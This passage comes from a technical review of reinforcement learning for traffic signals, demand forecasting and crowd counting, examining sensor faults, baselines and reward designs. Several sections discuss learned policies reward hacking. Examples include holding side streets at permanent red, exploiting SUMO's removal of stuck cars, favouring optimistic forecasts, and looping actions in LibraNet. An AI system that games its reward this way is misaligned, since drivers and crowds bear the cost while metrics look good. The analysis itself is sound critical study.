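A learned controller also depends on its sensors. In Rodrigues and Azevedo's test, each working sensor had a 1 percent chance of failing at each step, and each failed sensor had a 5 percent chance of recovering. A failed sensor reported an empty lane. At these rates, a sixth of the sensors were out at any time on average, and each failure lasted about 20 steps. A second version kept the same average share of sensors out but made each failure last ten times as long.

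Several design choices protected the policy against sensor failures. For each phase, the policy received the length of the longest queue in any of that phase's lanes, so losing one sensor often made no difference. It also received the time since each phase last had green, which needs no sensor. During training, dropout randomly switched off parts of the neural network, which discourages it from relying on any single input.

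| Fault | Travel time without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Short faults in single lanes | 315 s | 222 s |
| Long faults in single lanes | 259 s | 233 s |
| Short faults affecting a whole phase | 355 s | 286 s |
| Long faults affecting a whole phase | 437 s | 281 s |

With working sensors, the learned policy took 202 seconds and actuated control took 300. Even with failing sensors, the policy with dropout took less than the 300 seconds that actuated control needed with perfect ones. However, it had trained with the same kinds of fault, and a policy trained without faults became very unreliable when sensors failed.

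The test also covered only sensors that wrongly report an empty lane. A broken loop detector more often reports a vehicle that never leaves. Such a false queue might cause this policy to keep the light green, and a policy trained on missing queues would not have learned to ignore it.

Even when sensors work, they determine whether a policy can recognise a change in traffic. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* simulated a grid of 16 signals and repeatedly switched between balanced traffic and traffic that was three times as heavy from west to east as from north to south. The total number of vehicles stayed the same. Each signal used Q-learning with a table of estimated values instead of a neural network.

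Policies that stopped learning before the first switch did badly after it. Among those that kept learning, some could detect both standing queues and approaching vehicles, while others could detect only queues. Both groups struggled with the unbalanced traffic at first. The policies that detected both then recovered, and they handled the same traffic without trouble when it returned later. The queue-only policies had to relearn, because similar queues could mean different things in the two kinds of traffic, so learning about one overwrote what they had learned about the other.

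Recording each queue on a coarser scale, with 4 steps instead of 10, as much as tripled total waiting after one switch. The study concludes that better sensors may improve performance more than better learning algorithms. That is plausible, although a neural network with some memory of recent traffic might compensate for poor sensors in ways the study's tables could not.

The experiment also calculated the signals' rewards from every vehicle's exact waiting time, even when their inputs were not based on it. A real junction with only queue detectors could not calculate that reward, so its signals could not keep learning in the same way.

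### When every road is full

Laval and Zhou (2020), in *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, argue that signals barely affect how much traffic flows in a heavily congested network. A green light helps only if the road ahead has room. When every road is nearly full, a car can enter one only after another has left it.

Researchers simulated street grids that wrap around at the edges, so that no junction lies on a boundary, and compared three simple rules for traffic lights. One gave green to the longest queue, another to the shortest, and the third chose at random. In light and moderate traffic, the longest-queue rule usually produced the highest flow. Once cars filled more than about three-quarters of the road space, the random rule and untrained neural networks with random settings performed as well as the longest-queue rule.

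This removes the information that training needs. Laval and Zhou used a training method in which each update depends on the gap between the latest reward and the average reward. The reward is based on the number of vehicles passing through the junction. As a hypothetical example, suppose the roads ahead free up three spaces every half-minute, whichever direction has green. Either choice then earns a reward of 3, which is also the average, so the gap is zero and the update favors neither choice.

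When roads were at least 70 percent full during training, policies that started out random came to favour the *shortest* queue, and the lights stopped changing. Training in such traffic also spoiled policies that had started out good. Laval and Zhou do not know why, and they advise training only in traffic that still flows freely. By contrast, a network trained on two examples labelled by hand was close to the best in every grid they tried. In each example, one street was jammed and the other empty, and the correct answer was to give the jammed street a green light.

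In some grids where few drivers turned, trained policies moved more traffic than the longest-queue rule by giving some streets a permanent green and the streets that crossed them a permanent red. The reward counted only vehicles passing through, so it included no penalty for drivers who never moved. Laval and Zhou call this solution impractical, and it is reward hacking if the city wants everyone to arrive.

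The argument applies to congestion spread evenly over a large area, not to one overloaded junction in an otherwise clear city. In these simulations, trips start and end everywhere, and drivers who find a road blocked may pick another. Each training run kept the number of cars constant, so no policy could earn a reward for preventing a jam. Signals may well matter more before the roads fill up than afterwards.

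The learning method also evaluated each action only by the reward that immediately followed. Laval and Zhou report similar results from a more advanced method in SUMO, on a 9-by-9 grid. To reach such high densities without gridlock, however, they had to change how SUMO routes cars and prevent queues from blocking junctions.

### Cars that disappear after five minutes

Gridlock is common enough in simulated traffic that SUMO has a rule for breaking it. If a car at the front of a queue moves no faster than 0.1 metres per second for 300 seconds, the simulator removes it and puts it on the next road of its route that has room. Until a road has room, the car waits outside the network, where it is invisible. The count restarts if a queued car exceeds the speed threshold. The rule is on by default, but users can change the 300 seconds or switch the rule off.

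The rule can change which policy earns the most reward. Suppose one car arrives on a side street at the start of a one-hour episode, and the reward is minus the total time that vehicles stand still. Giving the car a green after 15 seconds makes 40 main-street cars wait 10 seconds each. These are the total waits, in seconds:

| | Let the car through | Never give it a green |
|---|---|---|
| Rule switched off | 15 + 400 = 415 | 3,600 |
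| SUMO's default | 15 + 400 = 415 | 300 |

The best policy lets the car through when the rule is switched off, but under the default setting it holds the car at red until the simulator removes it. Each removal also lets the next car move up and start its own five-minute count, so a lane that never gets a green still loses up to 12 cars an hour. If fewer cars than that arrive, the queue doesn't keep growing even under a permanent red, so the designer may not notice the problem.

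A reward for reducing accumulated waiting time, like the one in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, has a related problem because it counts only cars on the roads into the junction. When SUMO removes a car that has waited 300 seconds, the recorded waiting time falls by 300 seconds, and the policy receives the same reward as if it had let the car through. With a decision every five seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, never letting a car through reduces the policy's discounted return by about 500 if the car stays, but only by about 62 if SUMO removes it after five minutes. In that study, a 50-second limit on green lights prevented any approach from being held at red permanently.

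None of these studies documents a policy that learned to exploit the rule, so the risk is inferred from the arithmetic. A policy could still learn to do so, because training favours whatever scores well, and ignoring a quiet side street may score well under the default.

The rule can also make other tests too easy. A car stuck behind a stopped vehicle may disappear after five minutes, so a simulated incident can cause a shorter queue than a real one. By default, SUMO also moves the rear car on immediately after a collision, so a crash doesn't block the road, which matters most for policies that drive vehicles.

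Switching the rule off is simple, but one gridlocked junction can then freeze much of the network. The sumo-user mailing list thread *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?* recommends changing the time limit and checking whether the results change much. One contributor, who worked on a simulation of Berlin, did not worry if the rule affected fewer than 1 in 250 vehicles.

That rule of thumb is risky for a learned signal. At a junction with 2,000 vehicles an hour, 1 in 250 is 8 vehicles an hour, which could be all the traffic on a quiet side street. Researchers should therefore count removals separately for each approach. They should also repeat both the training and the test with a different time limit, because if the policy depends on removals, changing the limit only in the test would reveal the problem but not fix it.

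### Which controller to beat

The size of a learned controller's advantage also depends on the controller it is compared with. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton, 2021) compared learned controllers with two commercial systems, MOVA and Surtrac, in the simulator Vissim. MOVA, a British system, uses detectors to estimate the traffic in each lane and extends a green light while its calculations favour doing so. In Surtrac, each junction schedules its green lights around approaching groups of vehicles and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way.

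The table gives total delay over one simulated hour, in thousands of seconds. The learned controllers are two types of deep Q-network whose reward is the negative of the total queue length.

| Controller | Simple crossroads, no turning | Three lanes per approach, 4 phases | Three lanes per approach, 8 phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 144 | not tested | not tested |
| Surtrac | 29 | not tested | not tested |
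| MOVA | 27 | 260 | 165 |
| Learned | 21 to 28 | 135 to 156 | 71 to 73 |

At the simple crossroads, the better of the two learned controllers had 85 percent less delay than the fixed cycle but only 22 percent less than MOVA. The other did slightly worse than MOVA. Reporting only the comparison with the fixed cycle would have made a modest improvement look much larger.

The gap was much wider at the larger junction, which had eight phases. Learned control produced about 43 percent of MOVA's delay there (the paper's text gives about a third, but its own figures do not support that). However, the researchers set up MOVA themselves, without fine-tuning the many settings that a traffic engineer would normally adjust for the site. They point out that they had not fully tuned the learned controllers either, but they did train the networks for hundreds of episodes and select the best performers for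 the test. It is unknown how much of the gap an experienced MOVA engineer could close.

Other studies differ just as much in their choice of baseline. Rodrigues and Azevedo ran actuated control on the simulator's default settings, which probably favoured their policy. Song and colleagues compared theirs only with max pressure, in a setting that breaks one of max pressure's main assumptions. Kwesiga and colleagues set a harder test by optimising the actuated timings for each traffic pattern, including patterns the policies had not trained on. Their 11 to 32 percent reduction in delay is therefore more impressive than a larger gain over a default plan, even though it comes from a single invented junction.

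A fair comparison would give the conventional controller a similar chance to adapt to the junction. Jayawardana and colleagues note that an ordinary computer can tune a fixed-time plan, and such plans beat all four of their learned controllers. The greedy rule needs even less computing, and it beat learned control in two of the four networks in the incident table. Any new learned controller should have to beat a tuned fixed-time plan, the greedy rule and well-tuned actuated control at every type of junction where a city plans to use it.

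## Reward studies in forecasting

Unlike a signal controller, a forecasting model can learn from stored records that already contain the right answers. Supervised training uses those answers directly. Reinforcement learning uses them less directly and is worthwhile only in some cases.

### What reinforcement learning can add

Suppose a model forecasts 90 bus passengers and 100 turn up. If the reward is minus the squared error, it is −100. Ordinary training uses the derivative of the reward, which here is 20 per passenger added to the forecast.

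Proximal policy optimization and related methods estimate the slope of the reward without differentiating it. They draw forecasts at random around 90 and check which receive higher rewards. If the draws have a standard deviation of 5, a forecast f contributes reward × (f − 90)/25 to the estimated slope.

| Forecast drawn | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | −225 | +45 |
| 95 | −25 | −5 |
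| Average | −125 | +20 |

The two contributions average to the correct value, but each is far off on its own, and the one from the better forecast has the wrong sign. Subtracting the average reward first makes both contributions exactly 20, though some noise would remain with ordinary random draws. The program does extra work to estimate a number that supervised training calculates exactly.

Reinforcement learning can be worth the extra work when the score has no useful gradient. For example, if a model scores 1 for naming the busiest hour correctly and 0 otherwise, a small change in the forecast usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Reinforcement learning can also train a system to choose between forecasting models or decide when to issue a new forecast. It is also useful when people respond to the forecast, because each forecast then affects what the system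 observes next.

### Mean, median or quantile

The reward determines which number is the best forecast, regardless of the training method. Suppose a station had 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,600 passengers in the peak hour on five days that looked alike beforehand. A football match, which the model could not foresee, caused the last figure. The table gives the average penalty for three possible forecasts.

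| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error, shortfalls count 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (median) | 75,000 | **160** | 1,200 |
| 1,100 (mean) | **65,000** | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,600 (90th percentile) | 315,000 | 500 | **500** |

Average squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, and average absolute error is lowest when it is the median. If forecasts that are too low and too high carry different penalties per passenger, the best forecast is a quantile, a level that demand stays below on a given share of days. If the penalty is 9 for each passenger the forecast is too low and 1 for each passenger it is too high, raising the forecast by one passenger adds 1 to the penalty on each day when demand is lower and removes 9 on each day when it is higher. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the average penalty until demand exceeds the forecast on only one day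 in ten.

An operator deciding how many trains to run may want the last forecast, because a crowded platform is worse than empty seats. A model trained on squared error would forecast 1,100, which is too high on four of the days and 500 too low on the fifth. Better training would not help, because 1,100 is the best forecast under that reward.

### A reward that barely separates large errors

*Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward 2 × exp(−MSE) − 1, where MSE is the mean squared error over the forecast period. This keeps every reward between −1 and 1, which Cazaux and colleagues found worked better in practice. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the logarithmic score 1/(1 + log(1 + MSE)) in its reward.

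| MSE | 2 × exp(−MSE) − 1 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.59 |
| 5 | −0.987 | 0.36 |
| 10 | −0.9999 | 0.29 |

Halving the MSE from 10 to 5 raises the exponential reward by only 0.013, so a model that makes very large errors gets little reward for making them somewhat smaller. The logarithmic score falls much more slowly as the MSE rises.

The exponential also changes the best forecast, by an amount that depends on the units. If the station counts passengers in hundreds, the best single forecast is 975, the middle of the four ordinary days. The reward for the match day is almost exactly −1 for any forecast near 975, and would be if 16,000 people had come instead of 1,600. If the station counts in thousands, all the errors are small, so the reward behaves much like squared error and the best forecast is about 1,076.

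Cazaux and colleagues forecast share returns, not demand on public infrastructure. They started from a model already fitted by supervised training, with an MSE of 0.20 for financial companies. The reward still changes steeply with error at that level, so its flattening at larger errors mattered only for unusually bad forecasts.

Their best results came from group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method draws several forecasts for the same input, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division stretches small differences, which partly undoes the flattening. For a group with MSEs of 5, 6, 8 and 10, the scores are 1.62, 0.03, −0.77 and −0.88. The best forecast scores well above the others, but the two worst are still nearly tied.

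GRPO reduced the MSE from 0.202 to 0.195 for financial companies, from 0.120 to 0.118 for industrial ones and from 0.124 to 0.123 for technology ones. These small gains are relative to the original model, not to one given the same amount of extra supervised training. For financial companies, the original model's absolute error was 0.111, while the tuned model's is 0.108 in one table but 0.196 in another, for what appears to be much the same setup.

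### Rewards for accuracy and shape

If the morning peak comes at 8 a.m. on half of days and at 9 a.m. on the rest, the forecast with the lowest squared error is a broad, low hump that matches neither. *TimeRFT* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds rewards for realistic ups and downs. It uses GRPO to tune large forecasting models already trained on many kinds of data.

TimeRFT divides each forecast into blocks of consecutive time steps and scores every block on several measures:

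| Part of the reward | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | exp(−MSE), after scaling by the mean and spread of the true values | 0.9 |
| Variability | Whether values rise and fall within the block as the true ones do | 0.1 |
| Bonus | Accuracy × variability, plus accuracy × a match of short and long cycles | 0.01 |

The scaling removes the dependence on units, but large errors still get almost the same accuracy score. An error of two standard deviations throughout a block gives a score of 0.02, and an error of three gives 0.0001. The variability score ignores the overall level, so a forecast with the right shape still gets the maximum score if it is 500 passengers too low throughout. The bonus includes accuracy as a factor, so such a forecast gets little from it, but the bonus can contribute at most 0.02.

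TimeRFT also drops training examples that are too easy or too hard for the original model. An example counts as too hard if fewer than 70 percent of the true values fall inside the model's 90 percent prediction range. This filtering helped more than any other single addition, but in city data the discarded examples could include days with crashes, storms or football matches. The average error could fall even if forecasts for those days got worse.

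Li and colleagues tested TimeRFT on eight datasets, which cover traffic sensors in Seattle, electricity load in Texas and in Europe, transformer readings, solar power, weather, air quality and cloud computing. Compared with supervised tuning, TimeRFT reduced the mean squared error by 10 percent on average and the absolute error by 7 percent.

Supervised training can achieve part of that gain without reinforcement learning, because it can use similar measures of shape and the same selection of examples. The table shows the MSE on two datasets, each on its own scale, for models trained on all the training data.

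| Training method | Seattle traffic | European electricity load |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.421 | 5.379 |
| Supervised, with both additions | 2.263 | 5.160 |
| GRPO without the additions | 2.276 | 4.105 |
| TimeRFT | 2.032 | 3.767 |

TimeRFT's MSE was still 10 percent lower on traffic and 27 percent lower on electricity than that of the improved supervised version. Li and colleagues credit exploration, which exposes the model to a wider range of series than the training records contain.

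The gain may also arise because the two methods train for different tasks. The supervised version learns to predict each block from the true values before it, whereas TimeRFT predicts each block using its own earlier forecasts, as it must in deployment. Its forecasts therefore affect its next input, though not the traffic itself. A supervised baseline also trained on its own multi-step forecasts would show how much of the gain comes from this difference.

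### Letting the system choose

Lai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, used reinforcement learning to control how another network learns. A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and can make a practice forecast after each step. At every step, a learned policy decides whether to let the network see the latest value, whether to link back to an earlier memory, and whether the practice forecast should count in training. Its reward is

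q × [α/(α + error) − c],

where q is 1 if the forecast counts and 0 if the policy suppresses it. With α at 1 and c at 0.5, an error of 0.5 earns 0.17, an error of 1 earns nothing, and an error of 3 earns −0.25. Suppressing the forecast always earns zero, so the policy does better by suppressing any forecast whose error it expects to exceed 1.

Lai and colleagues' system suppresses forecasts only during training. The finished system always issues a forecast, so it cannot score well by withholding forecasts during difficult periods. A milder risk is that the network may train too little on the hardest periods, because it does not learn from suppressed forecasts.

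The tests used hourly readings from 862 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, data on electricity use and transformers, and two kinds of non-infrastructure data, weather and flu cases. With the policy, the MSE averaged over eight types of recurrent network and three forecast lengths was 19 to 26 percent lower than with the best of six baselines, depending on the dataset. On the road data, it was 0.232, compared with 0.289 for the best baseline. These gains come from all three of the policy's choices together, so they do not show how much suppression contributed.

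Tao and colleagues built a system in which a language model picks diagnostic tools, chooses one of four forecasting models and then revises the result. The choices of tool and model are discrete, which makes them hard to train by differentiation. The reward also includes how often the forecast hits the highest and lowest points, a score that has no useful gradient either. The system had a lower MSE than all fifteen baselines on nine of ten datasets, which covered electricity prices, transformer readings and wind data.

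### When to recompute a travel time

A navigation service may update a driver's arrival time many times during a trip, and running a large neural network for every update takes a lot of computation. In *RLER-TTE*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small deep Q-network to decide whether to run the large network again or derive the arrival time from the large network's last estimate. Each decision affects which estimate is available at the next request, so the problem is sequential even though the decisions do not change the traffic.

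The reward has three parts. The first compares the new estimate with the stored one, the second penalises each recomputation, and the third makes recomputing more attractive the longer it has been since the last recomputation.

As printed, the first part of the formula mistakenly subtracts one predicted time from the other without using the true time. If the stored estimate is 500 seconds, the new one is 590 and the true time is 600, the formula rewards keeping the worse estimate because it is shorter. The symbols were probably meant to stand for errors, since a system trained to prefer short estimates would be unlikely to beat its baselines on accuracy.

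The tests replayed 9.7 million recorded trips in Chengdu, Xi'an and Porto. The table compares RLER-TTE with MetaER-TTE, the most accurate of six baselines, which RLER-TTE also uses as its large network.

| City | Average error, recomputing every time | Average error, RLER-TTE | Requests recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu | 90.7 s | 84.8 s | 26% |
| Xi'an | 103.8 s | 96.6 s | 24% |
| Porto | 58.3 s | 54.1 s | 23% |

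Errors were smaller when there were fewer recomputations, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to ignoring misleading data, such as one unusually slow stretch of road. Some of the improvement came from training the large network on easier trips first. Without that ordering, the error in Chengdu was 86.2 seconds. The main comparison leaves out simple rules, such as recomputing every fourth request, so it is unclear how much learning when to recompute improves on a fixed schedule.

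### Predicted traffic in a signal's reward

*FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts to train traffic signals. In the paper's example, two cars are waiting on the north–south road and one on the east–west road. A controller that counts only these cars gives the north–south road the green light. Route data from navigation services show that four more cars will arrive on the east–west road within about 30 seconds, so east–west is the better choice.

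FutureLight gives the policy predicted traffic as an input and includes predicted congestion in its reward. The prediction depends on the signal's actions, so every change of lights can make it out of date. A fast simulator follows the planned routes lane by lane and recalculates only what has changed, which cut the time for one New York test from 48 minutes to 0.6 minutes. Xu and colleagues report consistently better traffic performance and training more than 30 times as fast.

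A forecast carries different risks as an input than as part of the reward. Information about approaching cars is useful even to a policy whose reward counts only real queues. But if the reward includes predicted congestion, a policy can earn credit for preventing queues that would never have formed. If the four cars turn off early, the north–south drivers have waited for nothing, but the policy may still earn a reward for making them wait. A policy could also learn to favour actions for which the forecast is too optimistic, which would be a form of reward hacking.

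Training may not reveal such errors because Xu and colleagues, to save time, replaced the usual detailed simulator with the same fast model that makes the predictions. The forecasts and the training environment therefore share many errors, so a test in an independent simulator would be more informative than a high training reward.

### Forecasts that change the traffic

All the results above come from forecasting models run on stored records, not from systems in service. A published forecast can change the traffic it describes by leading drivers to change route, and these results don't include that effect.

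Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a motorway and an old road. The motorway takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 40 drivers on it, and the old road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 40. Without a forecast, 800 drivers take the motorway. If a published forecast predicts that the old road will be faster, 30 of those 800 drivers switch to it for each minute of predicted difference.

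| Published times (motorway, old road) | Drivers who switch | Actual times | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 and 20 min | 28,000 min |
| 30 and 20 min | 300 | 22.5 and 27.5 min | 25,000 min |
| 27 and 23 min | 120 | 27 and 23 min | 25,720 min |

The forecast of 30 and 20 minutes would have been accurate if nobody had seen it. Once published, it is wrong by 7.5 minutes on both roads, and the old road becomes the slower one. The forecast of 27 and 23 minutes comes true because it accounts for how drivers respond to it.

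Reinforcement learning has an advantage over ordinary training here because the system can learn how drivers respond, but the reward is harder to choose. A reward for accuracy favours the last forecast, although total travel time is lower under the inaccurate one. A reward for short journeys would teach the system to exaggerate the difference between the roads, at least until drivers noticed and stopped trusting the forecasts.

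A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a bus operator cuts services after a forecast of low demand, fewer people may travel, and the forecast will look accurate even if many would have used the cancelled buses.

Old records are as poor a guide to how travellers respond to forecasts as they are to the effects of a new signal plan. To learn these responses, a system would have to try different forecasts on real travellers, or on simulated ones modelled on measured reactions.

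## Reward studies in crowd counting

Researchers can score a crowd count, like a forecast, against a known answer, but someone first has to put a dot on every head in the photograph. In the usual method, described in *Revisiting Crowd Counting* (Khan, Menouar and Hamila, 2022), a program then blurs each dot into a small patch whose pixel values add up to 1. Together, the patches form a density map whose pixel values add up to the number of people. A neural network then learns to produce such a map from the photograph alone.

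*CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) still describes density maps as the dominant approach to crowd counting. Density-map models are trained with supervision on a known answer for every pixel, so reinforcement learning has little to add. The few counters that do use reinforcement learning are interesting mainly for their rewards.

### LibraNet

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) built LibraNet in *Weighing Counts*, and they believe it was the first crowd counter trained by reinforcement learning. LibraNet divides a picture into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and weighs each one separately, as if on a pair of scales with the block on one side and weights on the other. At each step, a deep Q-network receives a description of the block and the list of weights so far. It then adds or removes a weight of 1, 2, 5 or 10, or ends the weighing, which lasts at most eight steps.

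The weights do not stand for people. They add up to a label on a logarithmic scale, where each label means about 10 percent more people than the one below. The rewards depend on the true label:

- Ending earns +5 if the label is exactly right and −5 otherwise. The same applies when the eight steps run out.
- Before that, the best available weight earns +3, any other weight that reduces the error earns +1, and the rest earn −1.
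- If the label is more than 50 percent too high, the best weight earns −1 and any other earns −3. Liu and colleagues call this the squeezing reward. No such rule applies to labels that are too low.

The table tracks one block from the paper's example. The block's true label is 45, or about 10.5 people. The rewards and numbers of people follow from the published formulas. The numbers of people can be fractional because a blurred head can spread over several blocks.

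| Step | Action | Label | People | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 10 | 0.3 | +3 |
| 2 | +10 | 20 | 0.9 | +3 |
| 3 | +10 | 30 | 2.3 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | 40 | 6.4 | +3 |
| 5 | +1 | 41 | 7.0 | +1 |
| 6 | +1 | 42 | 7.8 | +1 |
| 7 | +1 | 43 | 8.6 | +1 |
| 8 | End | 43 | 8.6 | −5 |

At label 40, adding 5 would have given the right answer. The policy took small steps instead and ended 18 percent too low. Liu and colleagues interpret the small steps as caution about overestimating.

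The intermediate rewards also leave a small loophole. Because they are not potential-based, a policy can earn more by going round in a loop, as the bicycle rider did. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a policy that already has the right label earns 5 by ending at once, but −1 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.75 by adding 1, removing it and then ending. In another block of the same example, the policy reaches the correct label of 42 after six steps, moves to 43 and steps back to 42. This may only reflect uncertainty, since a trained policy has no access to the true label. The eight-step limit keeps such loops short, and they do no harm if the policy returns to the correct label before the limit.

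Liu and colleagues retrained the system without some of its rewards and measured the average error on Part A of ShanghaiTech, a standard set of crowd photographs.

| Training | Average error (people) |
|---|---|
| All rewards | 55.9 |
| No ±5 when the steps run out | 62.7 |
| No squeezing reward | 63.5 |
| No extra reward for the best weight | 149.8 |
| Supervised training to copy the best weight | 64.7 |
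| Supervised one-step classifier | 62.8 |

The classifier is the fairest benchmark because LibraNet uses its image features. Without the squeezing reward or the penalty at the step limit, LibraNet did little or no better than the classifier, so its advantage depended on details of the reward. The advantage was probably not due to chance, since six training runs with all the rewards averaged 56.4, with a spread of 1.8.

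In 2020, LibraNet had the lowest average error of the methods compared in its paper on three of four test sets. Its average error was 88 on one of those three, UCF-QNRF, which has about 815 people per picture. Supervised networks have since achieved lower errors. Farazi and colleagues report an average error of about 48 for the best network on ShanghaiTech Part A and list one with 77.6 on UCF-QNRF.

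### A graded reward

More recent work uses vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdVLM-R1*, trained two sizes of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, with GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same input. An answer earns 1 for following the required format, plus an accuracy reward of

1.5 − |estimate − true count| / true count

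if the error is below 50 percent, and 0 otherwise. A perfect count therefore earns 1.5, and one that is 40 percent off earns 1.1. The accuracy reward is always above 1 when it isn't zero, so that a roughly correct count matters more than the format.

Wang and colleagues compared this with an all-or-nothing reward, which gives 1 for any error below 50 percent. GRPO can learn only from differences in reward within a group of answers, and the all-or-nothing reward often gives every answer in the group the same value. Here are four possible answers for a picture of 500 people, with each answer's reward and its score relative to the group.

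| Answer | All-or-nothing reward | Score | Graded reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | −1.41 |
| 400 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.41 |
| 600 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from this picture, although one answer is perfect and another misses 200 people.

The test pictures showed sheep, video game characters, pedestrians, wheat heads and cars, so only some were of human crowds. The table shows the average error of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, by the number of objects in the picture.

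| Objects in the picture | Supervised | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 21 to 50 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| More than 50 | 59.2 | 83.0 | 50.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward did worse than supervised training at every size, while the graded reward did best, with its largest gain on the biggest crowds. For pedestrians alone, the average error was 32.3 with the all-or-nothing reward, 24.8 with supervised training and 20.6 with the graded reward. On pictures of manatees, which were not in the training data, the graded reward had no advantage over supervised training (8.2 against 7.9).

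Wang and colleagues also found that the model's estimates varied less than the true counts, with far fewer very large values. A shortage of examples of huge crowds may explain this, but the reward also favours low guesses. It divides the error by the true count, so it penalises overestimating a small crowd more than underestimating a large one by the same number of people. Suppose a blurred picture is equally likely to show 200 or 300 people. The average reward is 1.33 for guessing 200, 1.29 for guessing 250, and only 0.75 for guessing 300, because 300 is 50 percent too high if the true count is 200.

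### Later work

*REC-RL* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the straight-line reward with a bell curve, exp(−20 × relative error²). An error of 10 percent earns 0.82, 20 percent earns 0.45, and 30 percent earns 0.17. The reward is close to zero at 50 percent, which almost eliminates the sudden drop there. The model must also give a range before its final count, and it earns a small extra reward if the range is narrow and contains the true count.

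On the CrowdVLM-R1 test pictures, the 7-billion-parameter model's average error fell from 24.1 to 14.4 overall and from 20.6 to 11.1 for pedestrians. The smaller model improved by only 10 percent. In a separate test of the smaller model on pictures of everyday objects, the average error was 5.86 with the earlier graded reward, 5.62 with the bell curve alone and 5.48 with the range added. Those modest differences don't explain the larger model's 40 percent improvement.

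There is little evidence that either reward works for crowds of thousands. Farazi and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on standard crowd pictures with supervised learning and left the graded reward to future work. Its average error on ShanghaiTech Part A was 70 people, about the same as a specialist network with fewer than a million parameters. Above 1,000 people, its errors grew faster than the crowd size.

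Giving the model a specialist network's count, printed as digits in a second image, cut its average error across four test sets from 82 to 63. The specialist alone had an error of 84. However, deliberately supplying wrong numbers changed the average error by as much as 877 people, so a badly wrong specialist count could mislead the combined system too.

### From a count to an alarm

A reward based on relative error is the same for a 10 percent error in a crowd of 300 as in a crowd of 30,000, although the first error is 30 people and the second is 3,000. It also does not take density into account. If 6,000 people stand on 1,000 square metres, the density is 6 people per square metre. A count that is 25 percent too low gives a density of 4.5, which would not trigger an alarm set at 5. A count that is 25 percent too high would trigger it, but both counts receive the same graded reward, 1.25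 out of a possible 1.5.

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more dangerous crowds but also causes more false alarms. If the counter may read 25 percent too low, the alarm has to go off at a reported density of 3.75 to catch every true density of 5. If the counter may also read 25 percent too high, the alarm can go off at a true density of 3. Organisers who close gates at every false alarm could create a crush elsewhere, and police who ignore the alarms don't benefit from them.

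Penalising undercounts more heavily during training has a similar effect, because it raises the best estimate, as it does for a passenger forecast. LibraNet's squeezing reward is lopsided in the opposite direction, but it applies only to gross overestimates (about ten times the true number of people for the block in the table), so it may have little effect on the final counts. Still, all six failures that Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate are undercounts. LibraNet counted 2,770 people in a picture of 3,406, and 3.7 in a blurred picture of 96. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to scarce training examples, lighting and blur, and did not test whether the reward contributed.

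Even an exact total can hide a dangerous spot. Suppose the 1,000 square metres consist of two equal halves:

| | True count | True density | Reported count | Reported density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the gate | 3,000 | 6.0 | 2,200 | 4.4 |
| Away from the gate | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1,800 | 3.6 |
| Whole area | 4,000 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 4.0 |

The total is correct, so it earns the full reward, and an alarm set at 5 would not go off even if it checked each half separately. Errors like these are common. When Liu and colleagues added up LibraNet's errors region by region on a fine grid, the average was 113 people per picture, twice the error in the total, because about half of the local error cancelled out in the total.

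LibraNet's rewards at least apply to each block, whereas CrowdVLM-R1's apply only to the final number. *Getting to the Point* (2026) offers a partial remedy for vision-language models, which is to train them by supervised learning to give each object's coordinates before the count. Models trained this way handled unfamiliar images better than models trained to give only a number. An operator could also check the coordinates against the image, at least in a small crowd.

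Golda, Krüger and Beyerer, in *Temporal Extension for Encoder-Decoder-based Crowd Counting Approaches*, observed that counting each frame of aerial video separately gives noisy results. If the count is near an alarm threshold, this noise could switch the alarm on and off. Averaging over several frames would steady the alarm but delay the warning when a crowd builds up quickly.

A new camera position can matter more than any of this. LibraNet's average error on ShanghaiTech Part A rose from 56 to 98 when it trained on the street surveillance pictures in Part B instead of those in Part A. The supervised methods in the same comparison did even worse. An organiser therefore needs test pictures from the actual cameras, including some taken at night and some of dense crowds.

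### The Kumbh Mela crush

Before dawn on 29 January 2025, a crush at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival in Prayagraj, India, killed at least 30 people. A week earlier, The Standard's *India uses AI to stop stampedes at world's biggest gathering* (2025) reported that organisers were using AI to try to prevent such accidents.

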